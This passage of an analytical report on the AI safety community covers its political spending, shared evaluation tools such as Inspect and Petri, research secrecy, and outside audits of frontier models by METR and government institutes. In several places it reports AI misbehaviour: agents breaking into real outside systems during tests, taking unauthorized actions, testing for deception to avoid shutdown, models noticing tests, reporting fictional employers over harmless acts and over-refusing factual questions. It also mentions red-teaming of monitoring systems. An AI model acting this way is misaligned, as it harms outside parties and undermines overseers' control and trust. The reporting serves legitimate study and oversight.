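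He reasons that a small cluster of groups with similar donors and opinions is easy to identify and therefore to raise money against. When one network endorses a candidate, its rival has reason to attack that candidate, both to keep an ally of the first network out of Congress and to deny that network a victory it could advertise. The attacker can spend much less, as Leading the Future did in New York. Other politicians then avoid the subject. Leicht says congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI.

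Leicht's remedy is many separate organizations, each with its own donors, staff and political style. A Republican who worries about China might listen to a national security group but refuse to meet one with Democratic roots. A left-wing populist might welcome warnings about AI but reject anyone connected to AI companies. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, supporters in both parties must be able to explain a safety law to their own voters. Leicht accepts that such groups would sometimes fight one another, and that funders would have to give up control over tactics. He thinks these drawbacks are acceptable while nobody knows which safety policy is best.

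Leicht also sets out the case for a single coordinated effort, which rests on a different reading of politics. On this view, Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. Safety groups therefore need allies who care about other harms from AI, and they must keep those allies' trust by refusing deals that trade away state laws. A broad alliance of this kind defeated a proposed ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Supporters of coordination could add that division helps a lawmaker who wants a weak bill, because he is likely to find one safety group among ten that will endorse it.

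In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies joined specialist safety groups such as FAR.AI in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Coordination among such different groups makes it harder for senators to dismiss the request as coming from one faction. The December bills also favor the signatories' position, since none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

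The New York primary is weaker evidence for Leicht than he suggests. Lasher was ahead from the start, so nobody can tell whether Leading the Future's $8 million canceled out any of Public First's spending. Kovacevich also traces the creation of Leading the Future to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, which predates Public First. If he is right, the industry was reacting to the prospect of regulation, and dividing the safety money among more groups would not have prevented that reaction. Leicht's point about reaching both parties is more persuasive, and Public First Action seems to agree with part of it. In July it launched a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

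### Attacks on safety groups

Critics can treat many organizations as one if they share donors and people. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) does this. It is an advocacy piece by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it describes AI safety as a "reinforcing system". In its account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups find and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidize journalists who report them. It says the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators and regulators, who come from the same network.

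Some of the connections are real. Safety funders pay for research, policy work and journalism, and many people in the field know one another well. But the article often infers that people share a motive because they share an acquaintance. It treats the views of METR's chief executive on open borders as a reason to doubt the organization's model testing, and an adviser's old proposals for moderating Facebook as a sign of what AI rules would be for. Its argument is also hard to reconcile with the most alarming incident of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed its own agents' part in it and had strong commercial reasons not to exaggerate. Whether evaluators are independent is a serious question, but the article's list of associations does little to answer it.

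Some people who want AI regulated have a different complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leaders, and puts Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI and Andreessen. On this view, it matters little that one camp asks for stricter rules, because a few very rich donors still decide which candidates can compete. Public First can reply that its spending is necessary because its opponents would otherwise spend unopposed, but this concedes that voters might be better off if both networks stopped.

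Leicht hopes that open disagreement among safety groups would make them look less like a coordinated influence campaign. It might persuade a neutral observer, but a hostile one could still trace the groups' funding to the same few companies. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued more generally that pursuing influence invites this kind of resistance.

### What had become law by December 2026

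California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety. These laws are the clearest legislative successes for people who worry about severe risks, and safety groups had spent far less on state elections than they later spent on congressional ones. Bores helped write New York's law as a sitting legislator, before either network spent anything on his race. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the state later passed the narrower SB 53 with Anthropic's support. The lawmakers' expertise and the backing of a leading company probably both helped, but states also acted because Congress had not.

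Congress has passed no comparable law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside the companies and possibly limiting how fast capabilities grow, but only one Republican has backed it.

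Anthropic's access to lawmakers has not clearly made these bills stronger. The company argues that leading the field gives it a voice in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged its leaked draft bill against that argument and found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In this case, Anthropic had the access it wanted and used it to ask for weaker rules than some members of Congress were already proposing.

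Safety groups deserve more credit for helping to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. ARI and its allies worked hard against both the 2025 attempt to ban these laws and the 2026 draft, and the laws survived both. State legislators defending their own powers, child safety groups, and a public that had turned against the industry all helped. The summer's incidents also made weaker rules harder to defend.

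The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force, a body that deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which safety groups had requested for years. But a later president could drop the requirement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. Little of this record can be credited to campaign money so far, because the candidates who won in November do not take office until January 2027.

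## Open research and shared tools

The AI safety community competes for seats and votes, but it also gives away a lot of research and software. Its members disagree about whether some of this work should stay private.

### What the community gives away

Most safety papers are free online, usually as preprints, which authors post before peer review. Researchers also share datasets of test questions and study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding AI. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes how Transluce trained AI agents to write prompts that bring out rare, unwanted behavior in the open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

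Some freely released tools save other researchers a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to interpret. Few university groups had the computing power to train so many. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) expect Gemma Scope to help safety research in the long term.

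Transluce's Docent summarizes and searches AI agents' transcripts and picks out broken tasks and unexpected behavior. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. Transluce reports that some users also monitor training runs with Docent.

### Inspect

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical with the institute (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). The British government has funded much of the work since then through the institute.

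A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three parts. The documentation illustrates them with short stories about people moving objects around a house. The dataset contains the stories, each with a question, such as where a character will look for her sweater, and the correct answer. The solver puts the question to the model and can make it reason step by step, criticize its own answer or use tools. The scorer grades the result by comparing text or by asking another model. A researcher can run the same test on a competing company's model by changing a few words in one command.

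The testing group Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort (Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*). UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR has built its testing platform on Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to the code. US government evaluators helped shape Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analyzing transcripts, according to their parent agency, NIST.

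Even widely used free software can be hard to fund once it needs maintenance. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests whose users include METR, RAND and the British and American government institutes. In 2025 Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit that maintains it under contract to the UK institute, requested funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, received enough for 1.2, and appealed to the public for another $50,000 (Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*). Users had complained that some tests crashed or failed without warning, so each organization had to repeat the same checks.

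Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave $10,000 from a budget he distributes on behalf of other donors, and the researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Hobbhahn thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The collection survived and grew from about 90 tests to more than 200. Its shortage of money suggests that some of its well-funded users were free riding.

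### Petri

Inspect runs tests that people have already designed, while Petri automates much of the design. Anthropic paid for Petri's development through a fellowship program and released it in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, such as to find out whether a model will deceive someone to avoid being shut down. An "auditor" model then invents a situation, plays the users and simulates the tools the target model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults, so that researchers can read the worst cases first.

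Anthropic tried 111 such instructions on 14 leading models. Some models tried to report their fictional employers even for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. The finding is useful for understanding the models, but it also suggests that tests resembling fiction may give misleading results.

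Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score in the pilot, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to keep models from noticing the test.

The UK institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit Allaire founded, because it wanted the whole industry to see Petri's results as neutral (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Open code lets a competitor rerun the test, but whoever chooses the scenarios and the scoring can still favor one model, so independent management matters too. Meridian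 Labs now develops Petri with a team at the UK institute (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*).

### Free to copy, costly to use

Inspect and Petri are free to download, but both need a model to test, and most companies charge for access to theirs. Anthropic's pilot of Petri required at least 1,554 conversations (111 instructions for each of 14 models), and each conversation also used an auditor model and a judge model.

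Serious testing needs much more than the free software. UK AISI says teams also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track requests to AI companies, and enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models. Most teams build this infrastructure from scratch, so the institute published its methods in a playbook. That saves other teams design work, but they still have to hire engineers and pay for the computers.

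Some methods also need deeper access to a model than outsiders can usually buy. François and colleagues point out that certain standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy require the probabilities behind a model's answers, which services such as GPT-4's did not provide. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many academics feel they must join a company to study the best models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics do. A researcher may therefore need a scarce company job to use a freely published method.

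A company with the staff and access to use a safety method may still ignore it because it has no incentive to adopt it. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science of keeping child abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature, with the main obstacles being setting common standards and getting the methods adopted. In such cases, a law or a large customer's demand would probably help more than further research.

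### Which parts of safety are public goods

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, classifies the components of AI safety by how well they fit the economists' definition of a public good. Knowledge comes closest. A company can keep a new technique for reading a model's internal workings secret for a while, but such ideas tend to spread. Computing power, research funding and specialists are rival and excludable, so they are private goods. Incident response procedures are easy to copy, but the experts who can carry them out are scarce.

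Good safety work can produce a public good even when its inputs are not public goods. If precautions prevent a worldwide catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who contributed nothing.

Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish three ways of producing public goods, which suggest different uses for a donor's money:

- *Aggregate effort:* Many parties have to contribute, as with common testing standards, so money should go to broad participation.
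- *Weakest link:* One careless developer can endanger everyone, so the countries and companies with the poorest safeguards need the most help.
- *Best shot:* A single breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, would serve everybody, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the most promising teams.

Calling safety a global public good has drawbacks. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies that build the most powerful models may escape blame. Companies that have to share their discoveries may also spend less on making them.

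The hardest problem is that a safety advance may also make AI more powerful, or may require powerful AI to work. The Oxford report calls this the "safety-capability paradox". The table lists the report's examples of work that is easy or hard to separate from capabilities.

| Easier to separate | Closely tied to capabilities |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content | Technical research on alignment |
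| Tests of safety properties | Tests that require sophisticated reasoning by AI |
| Incident procedures and documentation standards | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Ways to oversee increasingly capable models |

Testing appears in both columns because safety institutes and developers can use the same tests. A safety institute can use the coding and reasoning tests in Inspect's collection to spot a dangerous ability early, and a developer can use them to learn which changes in training make a model more capable.

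### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example of research that serves both purposes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed from 2017. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second rates highly. This lets developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests without writing a rule for every case. The training also makes the model much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

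In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible plan for alignment was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it on their judgments. He expected the basic version to run into trouble once people could no longer judge those actions well, but the more advanced methods he hoped would solve this also rely on costly human judgments. Many researchers doubted that such training was practical, and RLHF was a way to show that it was. He thought RLHF research was good for safety only when it addressed real alignment problems.

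Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. He added that if safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have come more suddenly.

One critic commenting on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The $10 billion figure is a guess, and the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out improvements to the underlying model and the free chat interface. OpenAI had offered models trained with RLHF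 since early 2022, and they had caused far less excitement.

In another comment under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a reader argues that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, Christiano's work did less harm than his critics believe, but also less good, because the safety field would soon have had the method without him. The reader also concedes that most follow-up work to RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3. This weakens the case for developing RLHF early, since Christiano valued it largely as a foundation for better methods.

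Nearly every major chatbot company later used RLHF or a similar method, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that it mattered little commercially. This wide adoption does support the argument that someone would have developed RLHF without him. Some critics think safety researchers should have left RLHF to companies that needed it for their products, and worked on problems it does not fix, such as a model learning to deceive the people rating it. This seems a sensible rule for choosing projects today, but it was harder to apply in 2017, when few companies had such products.

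### MIRI's private research

MIRI responded to the same worry by publishing much less. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why publishing safety research could be dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that a programmer knows how large the error could be. It does not make computers faster, and a safety discovery like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can. MIRI hoped to find new principles for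 building AI that people could understand and direct, but it could not tell in advance whether its discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

MIRI also intended secrecy to help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much, since few of them used the institute's published theories. He still expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback and more difficulty hiring and raising money, but thought the research would go faster overall.

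Two years later, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project that had most excited him had "largely failed". He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. Money had not been the problem, at least by then, since Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. MIRI also kept publishing some other work, such as Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents.

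In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, after losing much of its remaining hope that anyone would solve alignment in time (*April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It had earlier decided to explain less of its work, but it now wanted to persuade governments to halt frontier AI development.

Secrecy made the failure less useful to others. Outside researchers could not examine the technical details to judge which of Soares's explanations was right, or learn which approaches to avoid. They also cannot tell whether the ideas MIRI withheld would have sped up AI, so the main reason for the policy remains untested. The failure does not prove that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too.

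### Withholding for safety and for profit

MIRI had no product to protect, so its motive for secrecy was fairly clear, but companies have more reasons to withhold research. DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned to commercial products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers mainly for how they would look. Some researchers avoided projects they expected reviewers to block. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's promise than about its drawbacks.

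These accounts are anonymous, but they fit Nicholas Carlini's complaint that publishing had become harder at Google DeepMind. They also suggest that the usual contrast between safety and profit is too simple, because a company may suppress a finding just because it is embarrassing, even if publishing it would help no competitor and endanger nobody.

Who still gets to see unpublished research is a good clue to why an organization withholds it. An organization that fears misuse can show its results to trusted safety researchers, even at a competing company. MIRI, for example, considered sharing some findings with other closed safety groups. A company protecting its lead will withhold even harmless findings from competitors, and one protecting its reputation will want to keep bad results from regulators as well.

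Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing sensitive advances through trusted intermediaries, or publishing the main idea without the dangerous details. An intermediary could also tell the public whether a company's stated reason for secrecy was plausible.

### The case for openness

In their report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, François and colleagues argue that openness itself improves safety. They say that outsiders can examine open systems, and that developers can fix a problem for their own users without waiting for the company that made the model. People can also adapt safety filters to languages and cultures that a large American company might neglect. Developers who control their own safety tools are less exposed to unexpected changes in somebody else's model.

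The report also draws on cybersecurity, where most experts think open tools help defenders more than attackers, who could often get the tools anyway. This argument is persuasive for software like Inspect, but less so for the weights of very powerful models. A company can fix a software flaw with an update, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. More than 45 people took part, including staff from Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral, which all distribute open models and benefit from the argument, as well as academics and others with no such interest.

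Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warn that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. They recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since that is currently the hardest safeguard to undo. They also want developers to retrain a model for harmful purposes before release, to see the most harm it could do.

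The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The contributors agreed that the most urgent research concerns the misuse of AI, the safety of open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight, such as by behaving differently when they notice a test. They also gave new prominence to preparing society for failures that nobody prevents.

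The document describes safety research as often "an area of mutual interest" between competitors, because they lose little by sharing it. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which lets companies withhold much of what they know. Still, a shared list of problems can help funders find gaps and researchers avoid repeating one another's work, even if no company publishes more because of it.

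### Publishing for insiders

Safety researchers may also publish too much for one another. Transformer, which is close to the community and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, makes this criticism. Many researchers post their findings on the web forum LessWrong or its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning journals and conferences. Some told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues.

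Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They feared that a small circle of scientists who expect to find scheming would read too much into ambiguous behavior, as the ape researchers did when looking for language.

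The community usually defends posting papers early on grounds of speed. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some overworked conference reviewers also hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to post a paper early, but they do not justify failing to seek out skeptical readers later.

Shared software gets some of this criticism through ordinary use. When a test in Inspect Evals crashes, a government engineer with no ties to its author has to find out why, and often reports the fault. An error in a paper doesn't interrupt anyone's work in this way, so it may last until someone repeats the experiment. Funders could pay academics outside the community to repeat the experiments behind its most influential results.

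## Shared evaluations and standards

Anyone who doubts a finding about a released AI model can usually pay to use the model and repeat the test. Outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. Unreleased models matter because companies use them internally, for example to write code and do research, long before customers get them. Published tests and results are public goods, but access to unreleased models is scarce, and evaluators have to get it from the companies they evaluate.

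Testing even released models can be legally risky because a company's terms of use may forbid some of the attacks a good tester would try. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, experts at a workshop with MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators and for more standardized methods.

### Where a company can limit an evaluation

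An outside evaluation of an unreleased model usually goes through six steps, and at nearly every step the company can limit what the public learns.

1. *Permission:* The company chooses the evaluator, the models and the dates.
2. *Testing:* The company decides how long the tests may last, whether to switch off safeguards, and whether to show the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before it answers.
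3. *Inside information:* The evaluator may want training records, incident reports and interviews with staff. It sees what the company provides.
4. *Drafting:* The evaluator writes up its findings, and the company usually comments on the draft.
5. *Publication:* The contract may let the company redact passages or veto the whole report.
6. *Renewal:* The company can decline to invite the evaluator back.

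An evaluator may soften a sentence because it hopes to be invited back, and outsiders can't see this the way they can see a redaction that the evaluator is allowed to mention.

Even evaluators with complete freedom to publish would have good reasons to hold some things back. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, advises them to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test. For example, if a company trains its next model on published test questions, a high score no longer means much.

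### METR's path into the companies

METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In early 2023 the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release to find out whether the model could acquire money and copy itself to other computers. GPT-4 failed, but the team could not test the final version or give the model extra training for the task, and either might have changed the result.

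ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and took the name METR that December. By 2026 METR was testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that autumn. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a lack of money probably did not limit its work.

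The terms of METR's access have varied a lot, even within 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Company's control over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Redaction | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
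| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. In a separate review that March, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report on sabotage, and gave its opinion of each cut. Readers could then learn, without seeing the passages, whether METR thought Anthropic was hiding anything important.

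On October 15, 2026, a month after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

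Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a substantial improvement on those for the October 20 review, which METR had agreed to earlier and Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

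Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. A month before the terms came out, SE Gyges's blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. The new terms strengthen METR's right to publish but don't resolve the concern about revocation.

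METR's involvement helped Anthropic investigate its recent security incidents even before METR published anything about them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company may check its records more carefully when it knows an outsider will read them.

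### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access announced on October 15. They made small changes after Anthropic commented on the draft but kept all their conclusions.

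Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives.

METR was much more critical of the evidence, which it called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers of the public version this without revealing the examples.

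METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict that spring. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do such research.

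METR's November 5 assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

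On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

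This is the best example so far of the benefits and limits of deep access. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". As with Anthropic's unpublished research, the motive could be safety, profit or both. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the points they would most like to check.

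An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have written these reviews, but METR agreed in each one that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how either organization would act if METR concluded that the risk was high when Anthropic had a model ready to sell.

### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. The models were already on sale, but each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could test more thoroughly.

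Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

A competitor has the expertise and computing power that many nonprofits lack, and it doesn't depend on the company it evaluates for income. It may also be eager to find faults. But in a mutual exercise, each company knows the other will publish a report on its products, which gives both a reason to be polite. Companies are also unlikely to share unreleased models this way, because a rival would learn about them before release. The 2025 exercise was useful for comparing methods, but it cannot replace an outside evaluator with early access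 to models.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is funded by taxpayers, so an AI company cannot punish it by withholding a fee. In 2026 the institute reported an incident in its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in which AI agents took unauthorized actions. Anthropic then said it also planned to examine the transcripts. The institute could announce the problem without waiting for Anthropic to disclose it.

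The institute still needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, evaluate it and fine a company that refuses. A law like this removes the company's control over permission and renewal, the first and last of the six steps. The Commission still needs engineers who know how to test such a model, and it has to compete with the companies' salaries to hire them.

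Legal access also doesn't make a test conclusive. UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of what a system can do, and developers keep changing their systems. An embedded evaluator who watches a model during training may notice things that a government tester who has two weeks with the finished model will miss.

Governments have also begun to share methods. A network of institutes founded in November 2024 has ten members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 it issued its first guidance on best practice, intended partly for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI hopes that agreement between the institutes will make results from different evaluators easier to compare. A small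 nonprofit can follow the guidance without belonging to the network or having helped write it.

### AEF-1 and the EU code

Evaluators have written rules for themselves as well. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations, including METR and Transluce. Its standard AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. A company must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish alongside their results. One item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor.

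AEF-1 has no legal force, but a small evaluator can cite it when a company offers poor terms, and readers can use it to see quickly what the terms were. If most respected evaluators insist on the same conditions, a company will also find it harder to pick the evaluator that asks for the least.

The companies wrote their own account of outside testing through the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association. It describes how third-party assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

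The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more simply show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

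That chapter covers the most powerful models. Developers are expected to assess severe risks, report serious incidents, and have qualified independent evaluators test a model. They can skip the independent testing in some cases, for instance when a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or when an early search turns up no qualified evaluator. Evaluators are also supposed to get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define this very precisely. Researchers have since proposed several levels of access to fill the gap. Depending on which level is chosen, an evaluator could get a few days with a chat interface or a close look at the model and its training.

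### When a standard favors its authors

A written standard is nonrival, and both AEF-1 and the EU code are free to read, so in that respect they are public goods. But a standard also determines who qualifies for something, such as a contract or a legal presumption of good conduct, and that status can be positional.

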